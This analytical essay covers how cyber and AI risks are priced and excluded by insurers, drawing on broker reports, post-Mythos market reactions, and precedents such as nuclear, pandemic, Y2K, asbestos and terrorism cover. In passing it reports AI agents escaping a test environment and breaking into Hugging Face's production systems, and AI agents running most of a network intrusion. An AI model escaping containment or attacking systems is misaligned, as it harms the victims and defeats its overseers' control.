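### Fast claims, slow claims and the directors' precedent

Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, said in a May 2026 report that how long cyber prices can keep falling while claims rise depends on who suffers the loss first. Howden Re earns its money by arranging cover for insurers, so it benefits if they decide they need more.

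A first-party loss, such as a ransom or the cost of a closed factory, falls on the customer. The customer knows about it at once and files a claim. A third-party loss falls on someone else, who must claim against the customer, often by suing. The ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021 were mostly first-party, so insurers could see their size quickly. Insurers also had little loss history to reassure them, and Howden Re thinks this uncertainty made prices rise more steeply.

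By contrast, prices for directors and officers liability insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers, kept falling while combined ratios were far above 100%. This was probably because such cases can last for years and insurers had underestimated their cost. Howden Re concludes that a falling margin alone does not stop prices from falling.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 million, spends $30 million on expenses and will eventually pay $84 million in claims, for a true combined ratio of 114%. If every claim is first-party, its accounts will show roughly that within a year or so. If half the claims cost comes from lawsuits, and the insurer at first estimates only half of that part, it will report claims of $63 million and a combined ratio of 93%. It would think it was making money and might cut prices again.

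Howden Re argues that cyber losses are shifting towards the kind that emerge slowly. Criminals increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it, either as well as locking files or instead. The number of victims named on the websites where gangs post stolen data rose from 1,460 in 2020 to 8,158 in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell sharply. A firm that refuses to pay saves the ransom, but the people whose data appears online may sue it. Prices could therefore keep falling for some time after cyber insurance stops being profitable.

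The comparison is sensible but rests on two markets and a few charts. Directors' insurance differs from cyber in other ways, and Howden Re itself says that several causes usually combine to turn a market. Newer evidence suggests that fast losses are growing again. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) counted 38% more ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The increase is large, though it comes from the caseload of one firm that sells security services. If the increase lasts, insurers would see the cost sooner than Howden Re expected in May.

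### A moderate loss could be enough

Insurers usually test themselves against a 1-in-200-year loss, but Howden Re argues that a much smaller one could turn the cyber market. It compared bad years for US property insurance with a model of cyber catastrophes that it built with CyberCube. A cyber year as bad as 2005, when Hurricane Katrina struck, or 2017 would cost about 40% of premiums, and in the model a loss of that size occurs once every 10 to 18 years. Howden Re thinks that even a milder year, like 2008, would bring a significant response.

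Forty percent of 2025 premiums is about $6 billion. Trout estimates that losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage were only 3% to 10% of premiums. NotPetya's $3 billion in losses would be about 20% of premiums today if they all fell on cyber policies.

A 1-in-200 loss has about a 5% chance of happening in a given decade. A loss that comes once in 10 to 18 years has a 44% to 65% chance, and a milder one would be more likely. If the model is right, a hard cyber market within ten years is about as likely as not, even without any contribution from AI.

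Howden Re gives two reasons why cyber insurance is so sensitive. First, the market is young and much more concentrated than property insurance. Ten insurers collect about 40% of the premiums, and reinsurance is more concentrated still, so a few companies pulling back would remove a lot of capacity. Second, the reinsurance that insurers buy against a bad year may not help after a moderate event, because it often pays only once total losses pass a high threshold. In the past three or four years, many insurers have also reinsured less of their ordinary business to keep more of the profit.

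Howden Re recommends reinsurance that covers moderate and repeated losses, which it sells. Its argument also relies on analogy, since no year has had $6 billion in cyber losses. But the ransomware episode supports the argument, because a 30-point rise in loss ratios was enough to more than double US prices, and a loss of 40% of premiums would be larger.

S&P Global Ratings, which assesses insurers' finances and does not arrange their reinsurance, is less worried. It thinks insurers are more likely to raise prices gradually and keep their combined ratios below 100% than to keep undercutting one another, lose money for a year or more and then raise prices sharply, as they did in 2021. It bases this on US price cuts, which were already slowing. The forecast has held so far, but the slow claims in Howden Re's comparison would make the worse outcome look like the better one in the early accounts.

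### What insurers did after Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a technical preview of Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. It gave access only to selected technology and security companies, so they could fix their products first. Insurers faced the possibility that attackers would soon use similar tools on thousands of customers at once.

CyberCube estimated how far an insurer's claims could exceed its plan over a twelve-month policy, before it could reprice. Its model gave a 25% chance of claims at least 10 points above plan in a year, a 10% chance of 20 points and a low single-digit chance of a repeat of the 30-point rise. At those odds, an insurer planning for a combined ratio of 95% would lose money in at least one year in four. The estimates leave out price cuts, which make such years more likely.

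Most of the industry's first reactions were calm. Airmic, the British association of corporate risk managers, found no evidence of immediate changes to prices or policies, and noted that standard cyber cover applies whatever tools the attacker uses. *After Mythos*, from the cyber insurer Coalition, called the model a real turning point but not the end of cyber insurance. In Sclafane (2026), *Mythos Myths*, the insurance executive Jim Williamson said that the media tended to exaggerate such things and that defenders had the advantage. Sam Cheshire of the broker Gallagher told Garlick that Mythos was unlikely to harden the market immediately.

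By October little had changed. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, was warning that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. Sellers (2026) observed in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that insurers' prices did not yet reflect this.

Cyber insurance prices have nearly stopped falling in the United States and are falling more slowly elsewhere. US prices were already close to flat in the first quarter of 2026, before anyone had seen Mythos, so the slowdown there began before Mythos. Tim Nunziata of Nationwide told Snape in May that conditions had been improving for 11 quarters. In September, Snape (2026) reported in *Cyber rates keep falling* that loss ratios were rising and that prices might be near their lowest point. In November the insurer Zurich, which now owns Beazley, said that its cyber price cuts were easing (Rosanes, 2026, *Zurich posts record P&C premiums as rates signal a turning point*).

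**Policy terms** have become clearer and, on the whole, no narrower. In September Beazley added what it called a clarifying endorsement, which sets out how its cyber policy treats AI-related attacks (Insurance Age, 2026, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*). A cyber specialist at the insurer HSB argued that attacks using AI cannot really be separated from other attacks and belong in cyber policies (Snape, 2026, *You can't really separate them*). George Grimshaw of the broker Clear Group told Garlick that some insurers were privately discussing whether to exclude AI-enabled attacks. He thought Lloyd's might require this exclusion, as it has for some state-backed attacks. Exclusions for a customer's own use of AI are spreading faster (Fenwick, *The End of 'Silent AI'?*), but they deal with a different risk.

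Coverage limits show no sign of shrinking. Commercial buyers generally could still get higher limits in the third quarter, and Howden Re saw the first signs in 2025 of taller cyber towers, the stacked layers of coverage that make up a buyer's total limit. Insurers have mostly adjusted by asking more questions, and Marsh noted closer scrutiny of cyber exposures linked to AI. Tom Draper of Coalition told Dyson that insurers need to scan customers' systems for flaws as thoroughly as attackers do.

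Over the same months, the evidence about attacks changed much more than insurance did. Beazley Security reports that almost 37,000 new software flaws became public in the third quarter, nearly 80% more than in the second. Microsoft issued over 900 fixes in September, compared with 50 to 150 in a normal month. The share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited flaw doubled from 14% to 28%. In one intrusion, AI agents carried out most of the attack using known techniques. They tried several flaws until one let them in, moved through the network, stole data and kept notes for one another.

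Howden Re had named the number of disclosed flaws, and the number that attackers exploit, as its strongest early sign of a turn in the market. Both have now risen steeply and prices have not followed. The rise in disclosures is ambiguous, though. *Beazley warns AI sends vulnerability disclosures soaring* (Hughes, 2026) attributes it to AI, and Beazley Security explains that software companies are using AI to find flaws in their own code. Each flaw they repair is one that attackers can no longer use, provided that customers install the repair before criminals work out what it fixed. Many customers cannot keep up with 900 flaws a month. The doubling of attacks that exploit flaws is therefore more worrying than the rise in disclosures.

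So far, warnings have changed how insurers word policies and inspect customers but have not clearly changed what they charge. This fits the forecast that prices will move only after losses. Insurers may have a defensible reason to wait. Their policies last a year, so an insurer that waits for evidence risks charging too little for about that long, while one that raises prices now loses customers immediately. Waiting makes sense if losses grow gradually, but not if a single flaw lets attackers into thousands of firms in the same week.

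David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that insurers would respond if claims kept becoming more frequent, and that he expected them to raise prices for the industries under attack, not for everyone. Such targeted increases would be good evidence that insurers are pricing what they have learned and are not simply short of capacity.

### How fast AI claims would surface

The insurer AXA XL has described four ways AI could cause a loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL does not say which policy would pay for each. Applying Howden Re's distinction between first-party and third-party losses gives a rough idea of how soon insurers would learn the cost.

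| Loss | Who suffers it first | When insurers would know the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster who used a deepfake | The firm that paid | Weeks or months |
| Data breach involving AI | The firm, then the people whose data leaked | Months for repairs, years for lawsuits |
| Faulty AI output that harms others | The firm's customers or the public | Often years |
| Outage at a major AI provider | Every firm that relies on it | Weeks or months |

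Losses from AI-assisted attacks would show up quickly, as ransomware losses did. Beazley Security found that extortion typically followed one common kind of break-in within two or three weeks. If such attacks raised cyber loss ratios as much as ransomware did, insurers would probably see it in their next annual accounts and reprice within a year or two. An outage at an AI provider would be just as visible, and far more of the claims would arrive at once.

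Claims about an AI system's own mistakes look more like claims on directors' insurance. Someone has to notice the error, connect it to the AI system, find the firm responsible and sue. Even an AI failure that resembles a cyber attack can lead to this kind of claim. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The victim of such a break-in learns its own costs quickly, but it could take years to settle whether the AI developer owes it money and whether the developer's insurer must pay.

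The slow kind probably makes up most of what insurers have not priced. CyberCube has published a blank grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy, in which insurers can mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). Seven of the eleven are liability policies, which pay when someone else makes a claim against the customer. Insurance Insider reports that early court rulings have tended to hold the businesses that use AI responsible, rather than the developers. A great many businesses use AI, and most of them hold ordinary liability policies that do not mention it.

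Policies that neither include nor exclude AI would also slow claims for losses that are known quickly. Merck knew within days what NotPetya had done to it, but waited more than six years for the last of its insurers to settle. A firm with such a policy that lost a week's business to an AI outage could face the same kind of dispute.

The quick correction of 2020 and 2021 is therefore a reasonable guide to how insurers would respond to a wave of AI-assisted attacks. They already sell named cover for these attacks and collect the claims. For AI's own errors, directors' insurance is the better guide. Its prices kept falling after the business had become deeply unprofitable.

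## Risks that insurers excluded or priced before a large loss, and terrorism, which they did not

Economists mostly study insurance markets that have gone wrong, such as liability, pollution and cyber, because a risk priced properly from the start produces no crisis to write about. It is therefore not surprising that insurers in these markets charged too little until losses forced a correction. A fairer test of the claim that pricing always lags losses must also include risks that insurers excluded or priced before a large loss.

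Insurers sold cover for nuclear power stations before any had caused a large loss. They excluded viruses before COVID-19 and Year 2000 software failures before 2000. They covered asbestos and terrorism without charging for those risks until the claims came in.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance. Insurers had no claims to learn from, and an accident could have ruined any one of them. So they formed pools, each taking a small share of the risk, and offered $60 million of liability cover per plant. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the owner's liability for an accident at $560 million and had the government cover the $500 million above the private cover. Wood (1981) explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that Congress thought private insurers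 were exaggerating the danger.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No US nuclear accident has used up the private layer of cover, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

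Trout uses this history as his best example of insurers correctly pricing a rare disaster without a record of losses. Checking that claim requires estimating the chance of an accident that the premiums implied, which two groups of researchers have tried to do.

In 1973, at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island, Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, made the first attempt to estimate the chance of a nuclear accident from insurance premiums. He assumed that insurers spent 42% of each premium on expenses and expected to pay out the other 58% in claims. If they charged $1,000 a year for a $1 million layer of coverage, they expected to pay $580 a year in claims, which implies a 0.058% yearly chance that an accident would reach that layer.

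| Layer of cover for one reactor | Yearly premium per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 |
| $21 million to $40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,060 |
| $41 million to $95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,700 |

Wood compared these figures with the accident at Three Mile Island. When he wrote, claims from it had cost $25 million, which is in the middle row. The accident came after American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for a year is one reactor-year), so the insurers' estimate of 1 in 1,060 was too low by a factor of about two. A large government study in 1975 had implied 1 in 33,000, which was too low by a factor of 66.

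That is a success for the insurers, but one accident shows little more than that the government was badly wrong. One accident in 500 reactor-years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The comparison is also less favorable to the insurers if it uses the final bill of $71 million. An accident of that size belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the premium implied 1 in 1,700, although insurers paid some of that money in later dollars that were worth less.

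The premiums may not have reflected any belief about accidents. The manager of the pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, so the bottom row may show only the minimum price of capital. Wood acknowledges that his method assumes insurers made no unusual profit and charged nothing extra for bearing risk.

Trout relies on a different figure, 1 in 400 per reactor-year, from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which gives a plausible range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. The figure is based on 1981 premiums, which insurers set after Three Mile Island, so it is not evidence that they foresaw the accident. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another accident like it, whereas a rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about eleven. Reactors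 became safer after 1979, so the estimate may have been right when insurers made it, but nobody can now tell.

Another check is property insurance, which pays for damage to the plant itself. Chernick and colleagues report that the main property pool collected $242 million in premiums from 1957 to 1979 and spent $40 million on expenses. That left $202 million, plus investment income, to cover the $300 million that insurers expected to pay for the damaged reactor. The premiums were too low, but by less than half. I find this comparison more persuasive than either probability estimate because it requires no assumptions about what insurers believed.

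The insurers were therefore roughly right rather than accurate. But they were wrong by only a factor of two or three, and they had never seen a serious accident at an American power station. Pollution insurers did far worse, even though a dozen of them competed and they had a decade's experience of selling separate policies.

The way nuclear insurers sold the cover probably helped as much as their judgement of the risk. The liability pool held the part of the premium meant for claims and refunded what was left after ten years, so it could charge a cautious price without permanently overcharging its customers. Each insurer's stake was small. Chernick and colleagues calculated that even if the pools had lost the full limit on both liability and property in 1980, the cost after foreign reinsurance would have been less than 1% of the members' net worth. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance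 for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the pool had no rival in liability cover, so nobody could undercut it, and that the law required reactor owners to buy. The pool's engineers also inspected the plants, and Trout reports that the surcharges they set for individual sites matched the regulator's safety findings reasonably well.

Even so, part of the correction came after the loss. Chernick and colleagues put the cost of decontaminating the damaged reactor at about $1 billion, more than three times the property cover. The NRC later required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion in cover.

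Insurers also did not price a catastrophic reactor accident. The government took on that risk and charged fees based on a plant's power output, not its safety, as Trout points out. In the early 1980s, all reactor owners' promise to contribute after an accident replaced the government's coverage. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that such deferred premiums created only an illusion of coverage. Today private insurance and the owners' contributions would provide about $16.1 billion per accident, according to the American Nuclear Society. But the owners would together pay at most about $2.3 billion a year, so the full sum would take nearly seven years to arrive.

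The limit on private nuclear liability insurance rose from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million in 2024, but it fell after inflation, because $60 million in 1957 was worth about $670 million in 2024 money. Both amounts are close to the few hundred million dollars of cover that Trout thought insurers might sell to a leading AI developer.

### Viruses

SARS, a respiratory disease, spread through East Asia in 2003 and emptied hotels. The Mandarin Oriental hotel group reportedly collected about $16 million from its insurers for lost business. By December 2005 insurance brokers were warning clients about bird flu. One newsletter, Risk Alert, quoted the head of the World Health Organization as saying that a human flu pandemic was certain and only its date was unknown.

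On July 6, 2006, ISO filed a clause for its standard property policies that excluded loss caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill. According to *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006), property policies already excluded pollution and contamination, but some courts interpreted that exclusion narrowly. ISO feared that in a pandemic customers would try to claim for losses that insurers had never meant to cover. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that a second drafting body, the American Association of Insurance Services, filed a similar clause that November because of bird flu.

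People disagree about how much insurers had already lost. Podoshen wrote that property policies had not been a source of payment for such claims. California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other businesses told the California Supreme Court that the industry wrote the exclusion in response to losses. They had an interest in saying so, because they wanted the court to conclude that a policy without the exclusion must cover viruses. The hotel payment supports their account, though one claim of $16 million is not a large loss by the industry's standards.

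COVID-19 arrived more than thirteen years after the filing. A 2020 survey by US insurance regulators found that about 83% of business interruption policies, which replace income when a firm has to close, excluded viruses. American courts enforced the exclusion in the great majority of cases. Insurers usually won even without it, because most courts decided that a virus does not cause the "direct physical loss or damage" that these policies require. The California Supreme Court largely took that view in 2024. The North Carolina Supreme Court disagreed, so the exclusion decided the outcome there. On the same day in December 2024, the court ruled for restaurants whose policy had no virus exclusion and against a retailer whose policy excluded viral contamination.

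Insurers did worse outside the United States. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled mostly for policyholders, though many of the policies expressly covered some closures caused by disease. An Australian appeal court rejected an exclusion because it referred to diseases listed under the Quarantine Act, which Australia had replaced several years earlier. Trout's claim that many insurers believed they had excluded pandemics and then lost in court fits Britain and Australia much better than the United States. Exclusions that define AI by today's technology or laws could fail in the same way as the Australian one.

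The exclusion protected American insurers, but hardly anyone priced the risk afterwards. In February 2020 ISO drafted two optional clauses that gave limited cover for closures ordered because of the coronavirus. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance industry response* (2020) noted that ISO supplied no estimate of expected claims with them. An insurer that wanted to sell this cover therefore had to guess the price, fourteen years after the exclusion was introduced.

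A few buyers paid for pandemic cover before 2020. The Wimbledon tennis tournament had bought it for years and reportedly collected more than £100 million when it cancelled in summer 2020. In 2017 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond for pandemics, which paid out about $196 million in 2020. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and held capital for them, and Trout says they came through COVID-19 fairly well. But when Munich Re and Marsh began offering pandemic cover to ordinary businesses in 2018, hardly any bought it.

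The experience with virus cover weakens the argument that firms will buy AI cover back once insurers exclude it. Businesses had lost their cover for viruses, and well-known companies were willing to sell it to them, but they did not want it at the price. Many probably had not noticed the exclusion.

### Year 2000 software failures

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Insurers knew the cause and exact date of the possible failure in advance, which is very rare. They could also see that one fault might produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

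ISO wrote exclusions for year 2000 computer failures in the late 1990s, and many insurers added them to liability policies before 2000. Congress reduced the legal risk in 1999 with a law that gave companies time to fix faults before customers could sue. The US government estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

Insurers' largest disputes were over who should pay for the repairs. Several big companies argued that their property policies covered the expense under an old marine insurance clause, which reimburses customers for preventing an insured loss. American courts generally rejected the argument.

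Insurers may not have needed the exclusions. The repairs may have prevented the losses, although some countries that spent much less on them also had few problems. Either way, insurers excluded the risk without estimating its probability, and the rush of exclusions turned out to be a poor predictor of a large loss. The same could be true of AI exclusions. Excluding the risk also cost insurers little, because customers had not been paying separately for the cover they removed. This helps explain why insurers exclude risks early much more often than they price them early.

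### Asbestos

Insurers can recognize a hazard in one line of business and ignore it in another. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the American life insurer Prudential, reported that life insurers in the United States and Canada generally refused to cover asbestos workers because of the presumed danger to their health. But liability insurers kept selling ordinary occurrence policies to asbestos manufacturers until the mid-1980s.

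A life insurer paid whenever a worker died, whatever the cause, so early deaths appeared quickly in its own claims. A liability insurer paid only if someone successfully sued the manufacturer. Few people did for decades, because injured workers usually claimed from their employers' compensation schemes and the diseases could take twenty to forty years to appear. A liability insurer that charged little for asbestos in 1930 may have reasonably expected courts to award little.

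Ignoring the risk of asbestos was much less reasonable by the 1960s. In 1964 the physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published strong evidence that insulation workers were dying of cancer at unusually high rates. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that asbestos manufacturers were liable for failing to warn workers, in a case brought by the insulation worker Clarence Borel. Claims then multiplied, and Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Insurers added asbestos exclusions to standard liability policies a few years later, more than a decade after the Borel ruling. The rating agency AM Best has estimated the eventual cost to American insurers at about $100 billion.

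Of the cases here, asbestos most strongly supports the view that pricing lags. Insurers had the medical evidence at least twenty years before they acted, and a clear legal warning about twelve years before. Their exclusions could not remove coverage under the old occurrence policies.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993 and another destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. In London, two large Irish Republican Army bombs in 1992 and 1993 led insurers to withdraw cover, and the industry and the British government set up a shared reinsurance pool. Trout remarks that attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, at home and abroad, produced no significant reaction from American insurers.

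The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers about $32.5 billion. Warren Buffett was then chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the large reinsurer General Re. That November he told shareholders that Berkshire and the rest of the industry had included terrorism in policies for other risks without charging for it. He called this "a huge mistake and one that I myself allowed" (Insurance Journal, 2001). He also thought only the government could reinsure terrorism on a large scale.

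Warren Buffett admitted in his annual letter that he had seen the danger and had not acted. "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does," he wrote, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Earnings Hit by Sept. 11th* (2002). *Warren Buffett's 2001 Shareholder Letter* explained that insurers had based prices on their experience of windstorms, fires, explosions and earthquakes, and had not considered how much they could lose from other causes. General Re had also taken on business without a safeguard that Buffett knew was important.

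Buffett's claim that he had thought of large terrorist attacks before 2001 is a problem for Trout's theory, which counts them among the risks that insurers had not thought of. Although people do exaggerate their foresight afterwards, an executive has little to gain from telling his shareholders that he foresaw a loss and let it happen. If Buffett is right, insurers can recognise a risk and still not price it, which weakens the case that constant discussion of AI will lead them to price it.

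#### Withdrawal and the 2002 Act

Insurers reacted to the attacks within days. Anne Gron, who helped develop the lost-capital theory, and the law professor Alan Sykes describe the withdrawal in the magazine Regulation (2002). Insurers refused to sell airlines more than minimal cover for damage on the ground. Without more, airlines could not legally fly, so the government insured them. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, insurers announced that they would exclude it at renewal, and some property owners risked breaking the terms of their loans. ISO reported at the time that state insurance regulators backed the exclusions after Congress failed to pass a law.

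Where insurers still offered terrorism cover, they charged far more for it. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover, and after the September 11 attacks insurers offered it $150 million for $6.9 million a year. Ignoring expenses, the old price would cover one total loss every 6,000 years and the new price one about every 22 years, and neither looks like a serious estimate of the risk to a single airport.

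Gron and Sykes think insurers learned that large attacks were more likely than they had believed, that the worst ones might be too large to insure, and that their estimates were much less certain. Insurers also had less capital and still carried terrorism risk on unexpired policies. The new information and the lost capital both pushed prices up. Gron and Sykes expected cover to return as insurers rebuilt their capital, and by late 2002 some insurers were again willing to insure airlines. But the airlines objected to the price, and the government's supposedly temporary programme continued.

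In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover but let them set their own prices. After an attack, each insurer would pay claims up to a fixed share of its premiums, 7% in the first full year and 15% in the third. The government would pay 90% of the rest, until total losses reached $100 billion. The government charges insurers nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies.

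Congress meant the arrangement to last three years. As the end of 2005 approached, ISO prepared clauses to exclude terrorism, or sharply limit cover for it, when government support ended. Congress then extended the law by two years and has renewed it repeatedly since. Four years after the attacks, insurers had still not found a price at which they would carry the whole risk themselves.

Insurers got better at pricing the share of terrorism risk they kept. Firms began selling models of terrorist attacks, and Trout cites evidence that prices came to vary by industry, though underwriters distrust the models. No attack has yet led to a payment under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, so the prices remain untested.

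Trout and colleagues warn that this sequence could recur with AI. They suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. The airline precedent they cite is only partly convincing, because the government quickly replaced the cover that airlines had lost. A withdrawal does the most harm when customers need insurance to operate legally or to meet the terms of their loans, and few firms yet need AI cover for either reason.

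### What separates the early cases from the late ones

| Risk | Warning | What insurers did | First large loss | Priced beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Known hazard, no claims | Sold limited cover from 1957 | 1979 | Roughly, up to a low limit |
| Viruses | SARS, 2003; bird flu, 2005 | Excluded from 2006 | 2020 | Only in specialist markets |
| Year 2000 failures | A known date | Excluded in the late 1990s | None | Hardly at all |
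| Asbestos liability | Life insurers' refusals by 1918; medical evidence in 1964 | Covered until the mid-1980s | 1970s onwards | No |
| Terrorism | Bombings in 1992, 1993 and 1995 | Covered free until 2001 | 2001 | No |

Insurers protected themselves early in three of these five cases, so they do not always respond too late. The cases give much more support to the narrower claim that insurers rarely charge an adequate price before a large loss. Nuclear insurance is the only clear exception, and even there insurers priced only a small part of the worst possible loss.

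A near miss does not seem to be enough to make insurers act. SARS helped bring about the virus exclusion, but the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, eight years before the towers fell, did not lead insurers to exclude or price terrorism. One difference is that health officials were publicly predicting an outbreak far worse than SARS, which gave insurers a specific large loss to fear. After the 1993 bombing, insurers simply paid an affordable claim for an explosion.

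Insurers did not reliably act on hazards they could see. Life insurers could see that asbestos was dangerous, but liability insurers kept covering it because courts had not yet made manufacturers pay. Legal pressure mattered more, and it took different forms. The law required reactor owners to buy insurance, which guaranteed insurers customers. ISO wrote the virus exclusion partly because courts had narrowed an older one. In the late 1990s, insurers could expect a wave of Y2K lawsuits on a known date.

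The number of customers seems to explain whether insurers priced a risk or excluded it. There were few reactors, so a pool could send engineers to each one and set different premiums. Insurers could not inspect millions of shops and restaurants for their exposure to a pandemic, and a one-sentence exclusion cost much less. Five cases cannot prove this explanation, but it makes economic sense, because examining a customer is worth the cost only if the premium is large.

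How easily insurers can separate the risk from their ordinary business also matters. Nuclear accidents are easy to distinguish from other losses, but terrorism usually causes damage through fire or explosion, which property insurance is meant to cover. Some state laws required insurers to pay for fires that terrorists had started.

The closest precedent for AI depends on who buys the cover. The leading AI developers are few and large, as reactor owners were, so a pool could examine each of them closely. But no law yet requires them to buy catastrophe cover, so the pool might have few customers. Firms that only use AI are as numerous as the businesses that lost their virus cover, and insurers can add an AI exclusion to their policies just as easily. However, an AI system's mistake often looks like an ordinary professional error or a faulty product, much as a terrorist bomb looked like an ordinary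 explosion. An exclusion may therefore be harder to define for AI than for viruses, and part of the risk is likely to stay in policies that do not charge for it.

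## How AI risk is insured at the end of 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry at the end of 2026 is in ordinary business policies that do not mention AI. American regulators have allowed many insurers to exclude it, and a few specialist firms sell policies that explicitly cover it, with limits up to $50 million. Hardly any of the prices are public.

### The 90% estimate

The usual estimate is that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Trout and colleagues published this figure, crediting it to a fact sheet from the broker Aon, where three of the co-authors work. They do not explain how Aon arrived at it, and they list December 31, 2025 as the date they consulted the fact sheet, which is odd for a figure about the following March. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, adds that some people in the industry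 think the report's warnings are overstated, because the company behind it gains if specialist AI cover grows.

"Exposure" could also mean several things. Suppose a thousand firms hold ordinary $1 million policies that don't mention AI, and 20 others have bought AI policies with $5 million limits. By number of policies, 98% of the exposure is silent, and by total limits, 91% is. But the 20 buyers are probably the heaviest users of AI. If each has a 10% yearly chance of a full loss and each ordinary firm has a 1% chance, the two groups have equal expected claims, and by that measure half of the exposure is silent.

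It is therefore safer to read the figure as "nearly all" than as a measurement. Other evidence supports this looser reading. Rosanes reported in September that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* says insurers are not responding to AI with broad exclusions, and their own AI products are narrow and small.

One published count seems to contradict this. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 ways that AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products, older kinds of policy and exclusion clauses. It found 461 combinations on which the insurance market had taken a visible position, of which 243 (53%) were affirmative, 127 (28%) were silent and 91 (20%) were exclusions.

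However, this count gives a start-up's new policy the same weight as all the standard cyber insurance sold worldwide, and 14 of the 26 items are AI products. Leung and colleagues also counted a product as covering a risk if its marketing named that risk, and they describe the affirmative share as an upper bound. Their figures measure the variety of cover on offer, not how much of it customers have bought.

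According to Trout and colleagues, the silent exposure is mainly in cyber, general liability, directors and officers, and technology errors and omissions insurance. (Errors and omissions insurance pays when a firm's bad work costs its customers money.) Insurers may not be looking for this exposure. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature way of governing AI agents. Underwriters may have turned away the worst customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

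### Verisk's optional clauses

Most American general liability policies use standard forms from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

| Clause | What it removes if generative AI is involved |
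|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The clauses define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code. They exclude harm "arising out of" such a system. If a shop's chatbot told a customer that two cleaning products were safe to mix and the fumes injured her, only CG 40 47 would exclude her claim. If the shop used AI to write an advertisement that libelled a competitor, both clauses would exclude the claim.

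General liability insurance mostly does not pay for purely financial losses, so the ISO clauses don't affect a large part of AI risk. An AI purchasing agent that orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100 injures nobody and damages no property, so any insurance claim would fall under another kind of policy, such as professional liability. Leung and colleagues judged that the clauses clearly exclude only 3 of their 55 kinds of loss, though they warn that a literal reading would exclude many more.

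### Broader clauses, and who uses them

Some insurers have written their own, much wider exclusions. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe the "absolute" exclusion that the American insurer W. R. Berkley applies to directors and officers, professional liability and fiduciary policies (the last cover people who manage staff benefit plans). It bars any claim that involves the use, development or deployment of AI. Leung and colleagues counted it as excluding 39 of their 55 kinds of loss, compared with 33 for the exclusions written for architects and engineers. The architects' and engineers' exclusions apply to AI-generated drawings, code and specifications, and cite research on how often AI systems make things up.

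An absolute exclusion could reach claims that have little to do with AI. If shareholders sued a retailer's directors over a bad acquisition, and an employee had used a chatbot to draft part of the analysis, the insurer could argue that the claim involves the use of AI.

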